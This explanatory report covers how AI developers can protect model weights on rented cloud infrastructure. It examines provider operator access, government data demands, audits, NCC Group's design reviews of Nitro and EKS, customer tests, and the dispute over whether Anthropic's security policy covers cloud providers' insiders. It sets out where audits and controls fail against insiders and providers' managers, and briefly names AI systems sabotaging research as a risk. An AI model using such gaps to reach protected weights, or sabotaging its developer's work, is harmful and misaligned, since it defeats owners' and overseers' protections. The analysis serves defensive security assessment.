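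Providers make both a legal and a technical argument. Microsoft says its contracts commit it to contesting demands for customers' data, and that it has won a case in US federal court over a FISA order. A promise to contest orders has some value because prosecutors may narrow a weak demand when they expect a challenge, but it does not help once the provider has lost.

As a technical matter, a provider can disclose only what it can reach. David said that Nitro puts customers' data out of AWS's reach, and de Bilbao said the same of data protected by customer-held keys or confidential computing. This is a good defense against a demand for copies, but a weaker one against a demand to change the software, because AWS writes and signs Nitro's firmware.

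### Does European ownership help?

Critics say that the provider's ownership matters, not the location of its servers. The French Senate inquiry report *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* called France's decision to host its national health data platform with Microsoft a clear error, "if not a political fault", because Microsoft is subject to American law. The CLOUD Act supports the critics, since it makes the location of data irrelevant. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud keeps its staff and management in the EU, but Amazon still owns it.

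EU law has rules meant to counter such demands. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data, which model weights usually are not. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with European law. An American provider could then receive an American order that it cannot obey without breaking European law, and the Data Act does not cancel the order.

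France goes further with SecNumCloud, a security qualification that requires protection from foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Geraud de Lescazes conceded that Google cannot qualify "by construction", because its nationality and capital are American. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, where it has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it. S3NS's main offering won the qualification in December 2025. Richard cites French state auditors who found that qualified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. French law requires this protection only for sensitive public data, so a private AI developer would have to choose it and pay for it.

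Google and Microsoft should not hold copies of the data that customers store with S3NS and Bleu, so an order to them for copies would yield nothing. But they still write the software that S3NS and Bleu run, and a government could conceivably order them to alter an update. Local ownership also does not fully protect a provider from American courts. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that providers with customers and offices in many countries may be subject to several countries' laws, and a French company with enough business in the United States could be one of them.

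A European provider also answers to European governments. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored. Some developers may be more concerned about the French or German authorities than the American ones.

In *Cloudbusting*, Brackett (2025) argues that cloud policy should favour measures that verifiably improve security rather than start with location rules. This is persuasive for weights, because attested machines hinder every government, while changing who owns the provider mainly changes which government can reach the weights most easily. A developer worried about American demands could combine the two by running attested machines at a French-owned provider, though the processors would most likely still be American.

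### Has a government demanded weights this way?

No public case shows a government using any of these powers to obtain a model's weights from a cloud provider. It may have happened, since secrecy orders and classified directives would hide such a demand. Transparency reports count requests or accounts and don't separate them by type of file, so a demand for weights would look the same as a demand for email. Google's range of 0 to 500 could include none or several such demands.

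A government that wants a domestic developer's model can usually ask or order the developer to hand it over. It has more reason to go to the cloud provider when the developer is abroad, has refused, or must not find out about the demand. Developers in those situations have the most reason to make sure the provider can't comply, and to ask for a contract that requires the provider to tell them about a demand as soon as any secrecy order ends.

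## How can a customer check what a provider says about operator access?

A developer that wants its provider to be unable to hand over the weights needs to check the provider's claims about its own systems. Most of the evidence comes from the provider or a firm the provider paid. Evidence is stronger when the checker can see more without the provider's help. A compliance audit is relatively weak evidence, because auditors work mainly from the provider's records. An expert review of a system's design is more informative, especially if the reviewers also attack the code. The strongest evidence comes from checks the developer runs itself, but these cover only some of the provider's claims.

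### Who picks the controls in an audit?

Large providers usually offer at least three kinds of audit. SOC 2 follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and C5 is a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

For SOC 2, the institute sets general criteria, such as limiting access to authorised people, and the provider chooses controls to meet them. ISACA's *SOC Reports for Cloud Security and Privacy* fairly describes such reports as independent assurance from a third party, but the third party is judging controls that the provider picked.

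Under ISO 27001, the provider assesses its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and why. Google Cloud (2024) has one for ISO 27017, a related standard for cloud services. One of its entries covers training employees to handle customers' data properly. A provider could meet this with a yearly course, which would not prevent an engineer from copying a file.

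C5 leaves the provider less choice, because the German state sets the minimum requirements. BSI's *Criteria catalogue C5* dates the first version to 2016. One criterion covers operator access. According to The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) IDM-07*, a compliance company's summary, the provider must tell the customer about every access to the customer's unencrypted data within 72 hours or a period set in the contract. The notice must give the cause, time, duration, type and scope of the access. This is stricter than Microsoft's and Google's customer controls, which leave out several kinds of access, so a developer could ask a C5-audited provider how it meets the criterion in those cases.

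heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that a 2026 edition replaces the 2020 one. It has 168 criteria, including new ones on confidential computing, and KPMG counts 14 controls on key management where the old edition had two. Auditors need not use it until June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, so C5 reports may follow the older edition for some time.

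### What auditors sample and what customers may read

A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are suitable on a particular date. *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026), from the German hosting company centron, says the auditors reviewed the company's description of its own control system. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period of time. Rödl & Partner (2025), an audit firm, notes that German health care has required the Type 2 version since July 2025.

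To judge whether a control worked, auditors normally check a sample of the occasions on which staff should have used it. Suppose that a provider's staff made 5,000 requests for access to customer data in a year, 50 of them without proper approval, and that the auditor checks 25. The chance of finding at least one bad request is about

1 − 0.99^25 = 22%.

If only one of the 5,000 requests was part of a theft, an auditor who samples 25 has a 0.5% chance of picking it. Even then, the auditor might not recognise it, since a careful thief would have a ticket and an approval. The sample also comes from the provider's own records, so it cannot include an access that left no record.

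Some of an auditor's work has even less to do with what engineers do each day. Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tell auditors to check that a provider commissions independent assessments every year. This includes checking whether the provider keeps a list of the relevant standards and whether senior managers oversee the assessors' independence.

Customers see only part of an audit's results. An ISO certificate is a short public document. A SOC 2 or C5 report is much longer, and providers tend to release it on request, as Atlassian does with the C5 report on its Jira software (Garg, 2026, *Atlassian achieves BSI C5 Type 2 for Jira, Jira Service Management*). The most useful part of such a report is the list of tests in which the auditor found exceptions. Customers should also check which suppliers the report leaves out. A GPU cloud that rents space in another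 company's building may have a clean report that does not cover the landlord's technicians.

Customers can sometimes send their own auditor. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct's *EU Data Protection Code of Conduct for Cloud Service Providers* (2020) has a section on the right to audit, but the code covers personal data, which weights usually are not. An AI developer would have to negotiate the right to inspect the systems that hold its model, and small customers have little chance of getting it.

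Audits are decent evidence that a provider has an approval process and mostly follows it, but weak evidence that nobody can get around it. They can also miss what an arrangement means in practice. Microsoft's paid assessor had seen the escort process, but ProPublica revealed that some of the engineers were in China.

### NCC Group's review of Nitro

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022 to review AWS's claims about staff access to Nitro hosts. The work continued into early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023) wrote the report, cited here in its German edition, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*.

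They assessed seven claims, all of them AWS's own:

- No employee can log in to a host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on a host.
- No employee can read customer content on a host's local disks or on encrypted network disks.
- No employee can read encrypted network traffic.
- Every use of the administrative commands requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every use of those commands.
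- Hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan interviewed several of Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and watched demonstrations by screen share. They also read internal design documents on an AWS computer, without taking copies. They considered the system from the position of its developers, the operators who maintain it and other AWS employees.

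The reviewers concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. They found no other way into a host and no emergency procedure for getting around the controls, which sets Nitro apart from Google's hosts. An operator's permission to run a command expires quickly and covers only certain machines, and a quota limits how many machines the operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. AWS said its internal attack exercises had also tested the log monitoring, with good results.

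Redford and Kuan's strongest conclusion on the software claim is that AWS's procedures would not let anyone, even a Nitro developer, add unauthorised functions to the system. If so, this would rule out a harmful update, the most dangerous route to the weights on a Nitro host. But they did not examine the software or attack the process that releases it, and AWS had blacked out parts of the document describing the distribution system. Their argument also rests partly on AWS having no business reason to let its employees see customers' data. That is persuasive about the company's policy, but it doesn't show that the procedures would stop a dishonest engineer.

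The limits of the review are wide:

- It did not include hands-on tests or a detailed look at how AWS built any component.
- It did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and their software, or the wider control plane of AWS's virtual-machine service.
- It did not cover the buildings or attacks by someone with physical access.
- Redford and Kuan could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them, or confirm that the real system matches the design.

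The Nitro Cards are a serious omission for a developer, because they can handle its weights in readable form.

AWS announced the result in a blog post by Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. The post quotes the finding of no gaps "as a matter of design" and directs readers to the report for the scope and method, but does not mention the limits. A customer who read only the post could easily believe that NCC Group had tested live servers.

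The review is also more than three years old. AWS has since announced the Isolation Engine and can update its hosts at any time. Redford and Kuan explicitly gave no assurance about later changes.

### NCC Group's review of managed Kubernetes

AWS hired NCC Group again in 2025 to review Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Developers often use Kubernetes to run a model across many GPU machines. AWS operates the servers that manage the EKS cluster, and the customer's programs run on other machines. The management servers keep a database that can hold passwords and access keys, so anyone who could read it might find the credentials a developer's servers use to fetch model weights.

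Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, reviewed eight claims over six weeks. The claims broadly match those for Nitro, with additions including a requirement that several people approve any change to the staff's administrative tools. Natesan and Leadbeater marked all eight "Confirmed" and found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise them.

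The reviewers worked in much the same way, using interviews, screen shares and internal documents, and did no hands-on testing. They also asked for specific evidence, including proof that operators' access is temporary and tied to the on-call rota. They again could not say whether the real system matches the design.

Two exclusions weaken the confirmations. AWS says that its operators' tools cannot reach customer content because they accept only commands on an approved list. Natesan and Leadbeater did not review the code containing that list, so they confirmed that a filter exists without checking what it lets through. They also did not examine the accounts that AWS's programs use or who holds the credentials for them, so their review does not cover an insider who obtained one of those credentials.

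An easier claim for customers to check comes from AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, which says that customers who switch on a cluster's audit logs can see everything AWS staff do through the cluster's main interface.

NCC Group has done deeper work elsewhere. In an audit of Kubernetes itself, described by Dave G. (2023) in *Public Report*, it reviewed source code and ran attacks as well as studying the design, and found vulnerabilities in several components. For Microsoft, it examined the firmware of Caliptra, a security component built into chips, and looked for ways to bypass the checks on loading that firmware. Design reviews can also be brief. In 2024, NCC Group spent 10 person-days reviewing for Google how one of its disk services protects data keys.

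"Independent review" can mean very different amounts of work, so a developer should ask whether the reviewers read code, attacked a running system, or only talked to the people who built it. None of this shows that Nitro or EKS has hidden flaws.

### Checking the machine before it gets the key

AWS explains how a developer that releases its key only after attestation can validate the documents that Nitro Enclaves produce, and notes that the outside system has to do the checking.

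Developers should also test whether their check ever refuses a machine. A developer can change one character of its program, start it and ask for the key. If the key service releases the key, the check is broken, even if every legitimate start has looked normal. The developer can repeat the test with a withdrawn version of the program and with debugging switched on.

A successful check covers only that machine, running that program, at that time. It can't detect whether someone has already copied the weights from a backup.

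### Rebuilding the software and finding it in a public log

If a program's source code is public and the build is reproducible, the developer can compile it and compare its hash with the one in the attestation document.

A public software log, often called a transparency log, helps to stop a provider from giving one customer a special version. It is a list of released programs to which its operator should only ever add. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value, called the root, represents the whole list. With four programs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

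root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)),

where H is the hash function. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. To prove that a program is on a list of a million entries, the log's operator supplies about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million, and the customer uses them to recalculate the root. If several outside parties keep and compare old roots, they can catch an operator who rewrites the list or shows different customers different lists.

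Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known system of this kind. Apple's devices send requests only to servers whose software is in the public log, so Apple could not secretly use an altered version without also defeating the attestation. But the log cannot prove that the published software is safe, because a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake could go unnoticed in public code for years.

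Ordinary cloud customers can do much less. They can rebuild their own programs, but on most rented machines they cannot rebuild the hypervisor underneath. AWS's plan to let customers read the Isolation Engine's code would help, but customers would also need a trustworthy way to confirm that their host was running that code.

### Opening a support case and watching the log

A developer can test an access log by putting a file containing a random phrase in a test bucket, opening a support case about the file, and asking the engineer to read the phrase back. If the engineer quotes the phrase and no log entry appears, the log is incomplete. On EKS, a developer can run a similar test by switching on the audit logs and asking support to investigate a test cluster.

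Without the phrase, a missing entry is hard to interpret, because the engineer may have solved the problem without opening the file. The engineer may also refuse or say that he cannot read the file. Either response would be consistent with a claim of zero operator access, but it would be weak evidence about the access of the team that runs the storage system, because support staff have less access than most operators.

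Even a perfect result shows only that the log records access through the support tools, not through a crash dump or a changed program.

### Refusing a key request

A developer with an external key manager can run a test by refusing every request for a test file's key. New servers should then fail to load the file, while servers that have already loaded it should keep working. If a new server can still load the file, probably either a service has kept a data key or there is a copy that the developer's key does not protect. The developer should repeat the test a few hours later, because a service may keep a data key for a limited time. The developer should also disable the key rather than delete it, and use a test project, since a mistake could take the real model offline.

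This test is better than the provider's documentation for finding out what a refusal does. It can't show what the provider's software did with data keys it received earlier, or whether anyone kept the readable file.

### Which claims rest on the provider's word?

| What the provider claims | Best available proof | What the customer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program is running on protected hardware | Attestation, checked by the developer | The hardware makers; on Nitro Enclaves, AWS too |
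| The provider cannot unwrap a data key without the customer's external key | Refusal tests and the developer's own key log | That nobody kept a data key from an earlier request |
| The access log shows what staff did | A decoy file and a support case | That staff have no unlogged route |
| A colleague approves each staff access | A Type 2 audit report | Accesses outside the sample or the records, and how carefully colleagues looked |
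| Staff cannot reach customer content on EKS's management servers | NCC Group's 2025 design review; the cluster's audit logs | That the real system matches the design; the list of permitted commands; the programs' accounts |
| Staff cannot log in to a Nitro host | NCC Group's 2023 design review | That the real hosts match the design, and every change since |
| Staff cannot reach data in Bedrock's inference engine | AWS's description of the design | Nearly everything |
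| Nobody at the provider has copied the weights | None | Everything |

Customers have only the provider's word for the claims in the last two rows, and for most of what matters about Nitro, because the reviewers relied on AWS for their facts. Contracts, such as AWS's service terms on Nitro, help a little because a false promise can cost the provider money, but the customer would first need evidence of a breach.

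No test can settle the claim in the last row, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged. A developer can look for signs of theft, such as its model answering from a server the developer does not run, but finding none would not prove that the weights are safe.

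## How much insider risk is left for an AI developer in a rented cloud?

No test can prove that nobody at the provider has copied the weights, so a developer has to decide which of the provider's people to defend against and which to accept as a risk. Anthropic is a well-documented example. It publishes a security policy and runs its Claude models in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Two of its staff have argued publicly with a critic about whether the policy covers those companies' people.

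### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties a model's safeguards to the harm it could do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had established whether the model could give that much help.

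The security rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) require the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees and governments that hack without a particular target. It excludes governments that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with similar resources.

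Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, are out of scope. So is any insider whom a government controls.

The difference is access, not skill. If the definition applies to a cloud provider's staff, it exempts the reliability engineers and platform developers who can most easily reach the weights. Just-in-time access would not change this, because an engineer with no standing permissions can still request access.

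Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". It gave two reasons. The first is that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights add little to the risk. The second is that the other danger it considered at this level, AI systems sabotaging the company's own research, doesn't generally depend on theft.

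Critics pointed out that the change came eight days before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, and that outsiders did not know how many employees the change exempted. They also argued that criminals commonly break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that doesn't defend against its insiders may not be well defended against criminals either. Anthropic's first reason holds only if a thief doesn't sell or publish the weights, which could give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

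Anthropic lists attacks on cloud providers among its supply-chain threats. It says partners that host ASL-3 models must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protections against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. Anthropic (2026) adds that vendors hosting its infrastructure must undergo independent audits, hold recognised certifications and accept extra contract terms, though outsiders cannot see the contracts.

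### The dispute of November 2025

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that weights are at most as secure as the provider that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many of their regions, so its weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres.

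Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could alter the access records. He said a competent team could then extract the weights "without too much difficulty". As evidence, he cited the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference, because most of the protections it recommends were not standard practice in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he didn't think its choice was especially reckless.

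Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. These are one person's guesses, and there are no past cases to check them against.

On Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and would probably send executives to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

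0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value,

and the theft breaks even if getting caught costs 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30%, of that value. This leaves out prison, which matters more to the executives who would have to give the order than to shareholders. Habryka's answer was that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over emissions tests with less to gain.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all of the company's cloud environments, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether the protections would hold even if a provider's executives supported the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with his concerns. Together, the answers suggest that Anthropic can meet its standard in every cloud without being protected against a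 provider's executives.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, confirmed that this threat was out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at AI's level of capability at the time. He was mainly worried about terrorists, and thought a theft by a large American company would add little to that risk. He also thought it natural to count a partner's staff as insiders if they have authorised access, because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons as a company's own staff. He agreed to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

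### What they disagreed about

Much of the argument was about who counts as an "insider". Habryka had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and none shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that counting provider staff would raise the number of sophisticated insiders to between 2,000 and 3,000, whereas readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100.

Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with permission to access the weights themselves, while the policy refers to "systems that process model weights". He had asked around and still could not explain the wording. The difference is large at a cloud provider, where many engineers may be able to work on a server without permission to access the model running on it. On Karnofsky's reading,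 these engineers are not sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's promise should cover them.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's reason for the change refers to a small number of employees. The standard discusses Anthropic's partners elsewhere, under third-party environments. Karnofsky cited a broader definition of insider from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which supports his reading.

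The factual disagreements are harder to settle:

- **Could a provider's team extract the weights?** Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but lacked authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult, but wasn't confident. Habryka thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to the hardware could do it.
- **Would anyone order it?** Neither side had evidence beyond general arguments about incentives.
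- **Does Anthropic have special protections?** Clinton would not say, and a private arrangement with a provider could change the answer to the first question.

Another commenter cited AWS's Nitro hosts and NCC Group's review of them to argue that standing next to a server does not give a person access to its data. This is a good reply to the fear that any technician could take the weights, but a weaker one to Habryka's scenario, in which the provider's leaders give the orders. AWS signs Nitro's firmware, and NCC Group did not review physical attacks. The commenter also treated AWS as typical of any competent provider, but Google still allows a few teams to log in to its hosts.

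The physical attacks on confidential computing give Habryka some support, though nobody has publicly shown one on a Nitro host serving a large model.

Habryka proposed three ways to repair the policy, in order of preference. Anthropic could add an explicit exception for major computing providers, use a word other than "insider" for the people it means to exclude, or at least define "insider".

### What the policy says in 2026

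Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, does not define an insider, so it adopts none of Habryka's proposals. It commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but this does not clarify who counts as an insider.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. One recommendation is that developers of models that could automate AI research should be able to argue that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not be significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The phrase implies that some insiders are not employees, but the controls Anthropic suggests are for a developer's own employees and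 contractors, including its chief executive.

Another recommendation is to bind companies to a credible industry-wide safety regime, whose members "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that a stolen Claude would run without safeguards. Anthropic would still lose whatever the weights are worth commercially if the weights were stolen.

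According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still aims to protect its weights against corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or governments with novel attacks. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, is protected against those two threats. It expects protection to get harder, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers.

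The report lists ten controls, which according to the blogger include:

- limits on outgoing data;
- approval by two people for access to weights;
- restrictions on where in the cloud Anthropic may store them;
- hourly sign-in for powerful cloud accounts;
- a rule that rejects powerful operations from unapproved locations.

Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls. These controls apply to Anthropic's own accounts and networks, so an operator working on the underlying systems could avoid most of them.

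Suppliers' staff have already misused access to Anthropic's models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remained reachable for about two weeks, though the contractors got no weights. The blogger reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but two weeks would be plenty of time to copy a model.

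### RAND's levels and other developers

The RAND study of weight theft sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop. The last column applies this scale to the dangers at a cloud provider.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Danger at a provider that it would address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hardly any |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | An outsider trying stolen passwords |
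| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A dishonest employee, or a criminal who takes over his account |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | An employee whom a foreign service recruits |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | A government using all its means |

ASL-3 falls somewhat short of RAND's third security level, because a key goal of that level is to reduce insider risk and Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most access from ASL-3. A commenter on Habryka's post searched RAND's study and found that its discussions of insider threats almost always refer to employees, so the study leaves unclear whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

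A provider acting against its own customer doesn't fit the scale well, because it has the money and expertise of a level 4 attacker and already possesses the machines. The level 4 and 5 defences that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which the key service runs inside protected hardware, would help against it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's scale in 2025, recommending roughly level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google owns the data centres that run its models, so the engineers who could reach the weights are mostly its own employees, and defining an insider is less of a problem. By contrast, OpenAI shared its unreleased weights with Microsoft in 2023. Critics of Anthropic's May 2025 change still considered other developers' security commitments worse.

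### When the host is also a competitor

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both sell models that compete with Claude. In November 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, agreed to host Claude. Habryka suspected that this made Anthropic's position worse because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's and Google's, though he said he was not confident about this. The Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture gives his view some support, although it concerned stolen sign-in keys, not the security of Microsoft's buildings.

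Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them a reason to protect Claude, because they would lose money if a leak destroyed the company's value. But a secret copy that only the host studied would not destroy that value, and the host's own model team could learn from it. On paper, Google has the stronger motive to make such a copy, because Gemini competes more directly with Claude than Amazon's models do.

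A competitor can also learn useful things without stealing a file. The engineers who make a model run well on the provider's chips may need to know its architecture, and may have colleagues who build a rival model. Habryka had assumed that the contracts would stop the providers from drawing conclusions about the architecture, so he was surprised to hear that anyone there might have authorised access. A developer can ask for a contract that keeps the hosting staff away from the model-building staff, but would have trouble checking whether the provider enforced it.

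Despite this conflict, several proposals would give providers more responsibility for protecting models. In July 2023, Anthropic suggested that governments buy only from AI companies and cloud providers that require two people to approve sensitive access and follow a secure process for developing models. Because a few American providers supply most leading developers, such a rule would affect much of the market without new legislation. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could act as "securers" of AI systems, as well as keep records and check customers' activities for governments.

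These proposals are sensible as protection against outsiders and dishonest employees, because providers employ far more security specialists than most developers do, and one improvement to their hosts protects every customer. But the proposals don't protect a developer from the provider's managers. Some could make that problem worse, because a provider that must check what customers are doing needs to see more of their work. Requiring providers to offer attested confidential machines would avoid this, since it makes the weights safer without giving the provider more access.

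### Which controls work against which danger?

An employee acting alone at a well-run provider is probably the smallest remaining risk, since he faces several controls and most of them leave a trace. The larger risks are an intelligence service that recruits two well-placed people, the provider's own management, and a government that can give the provider orders. ASL-3 leaves most of these larger risks out of scope, so a developer that follows a similar standard is accepting the ones it leaves out.

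The ratings in the table are for a model that runs all day, with each control used on its own. "Good" means a control would stop or quickly expose most attempts, "some" means it would block certain routes, and "little" means the attacker could largely ignore it. Nobody has measured how these controls perform against real insiders, so the ratings are rough judgements.

| Control | Employee acting alone | Bribed or threatened employee | Outsider using an employee's account | Provider's managers | Government acting through the provider |
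|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval and expiring access | Good | Good, unless the recruiter finds two people | Good | Little | Little |
| Hosts without a login | Good on the host; little in storage | The same | The same | Little, since the company signs the firmware | Some, against demands for copies |
| Lockbox and access logs | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Keys held outside the cloud | Some, for stored copies | Some, for stored copies | Some, for stored copies | Some, for stored copies | Some, mostly delay |
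| Attested confidential machines, with the developer's own key service | Good | Good, unless the recruiter finds a technician and an engineer | Good | Some, since the company holds the hardware | Good against demands for copies; untested against orders to change software |
| Citizenship, clearance and location rules | Some | Some, against foreign recruiters | Little | Little | Some, against a foreign government |
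| Audits and contracts | Little | Little | Little | Some, if a breach comes to light | Little |
| The developer's own account controls and data limits | Some, if he uses the developer's accounts | The same | The same | Little | Little |
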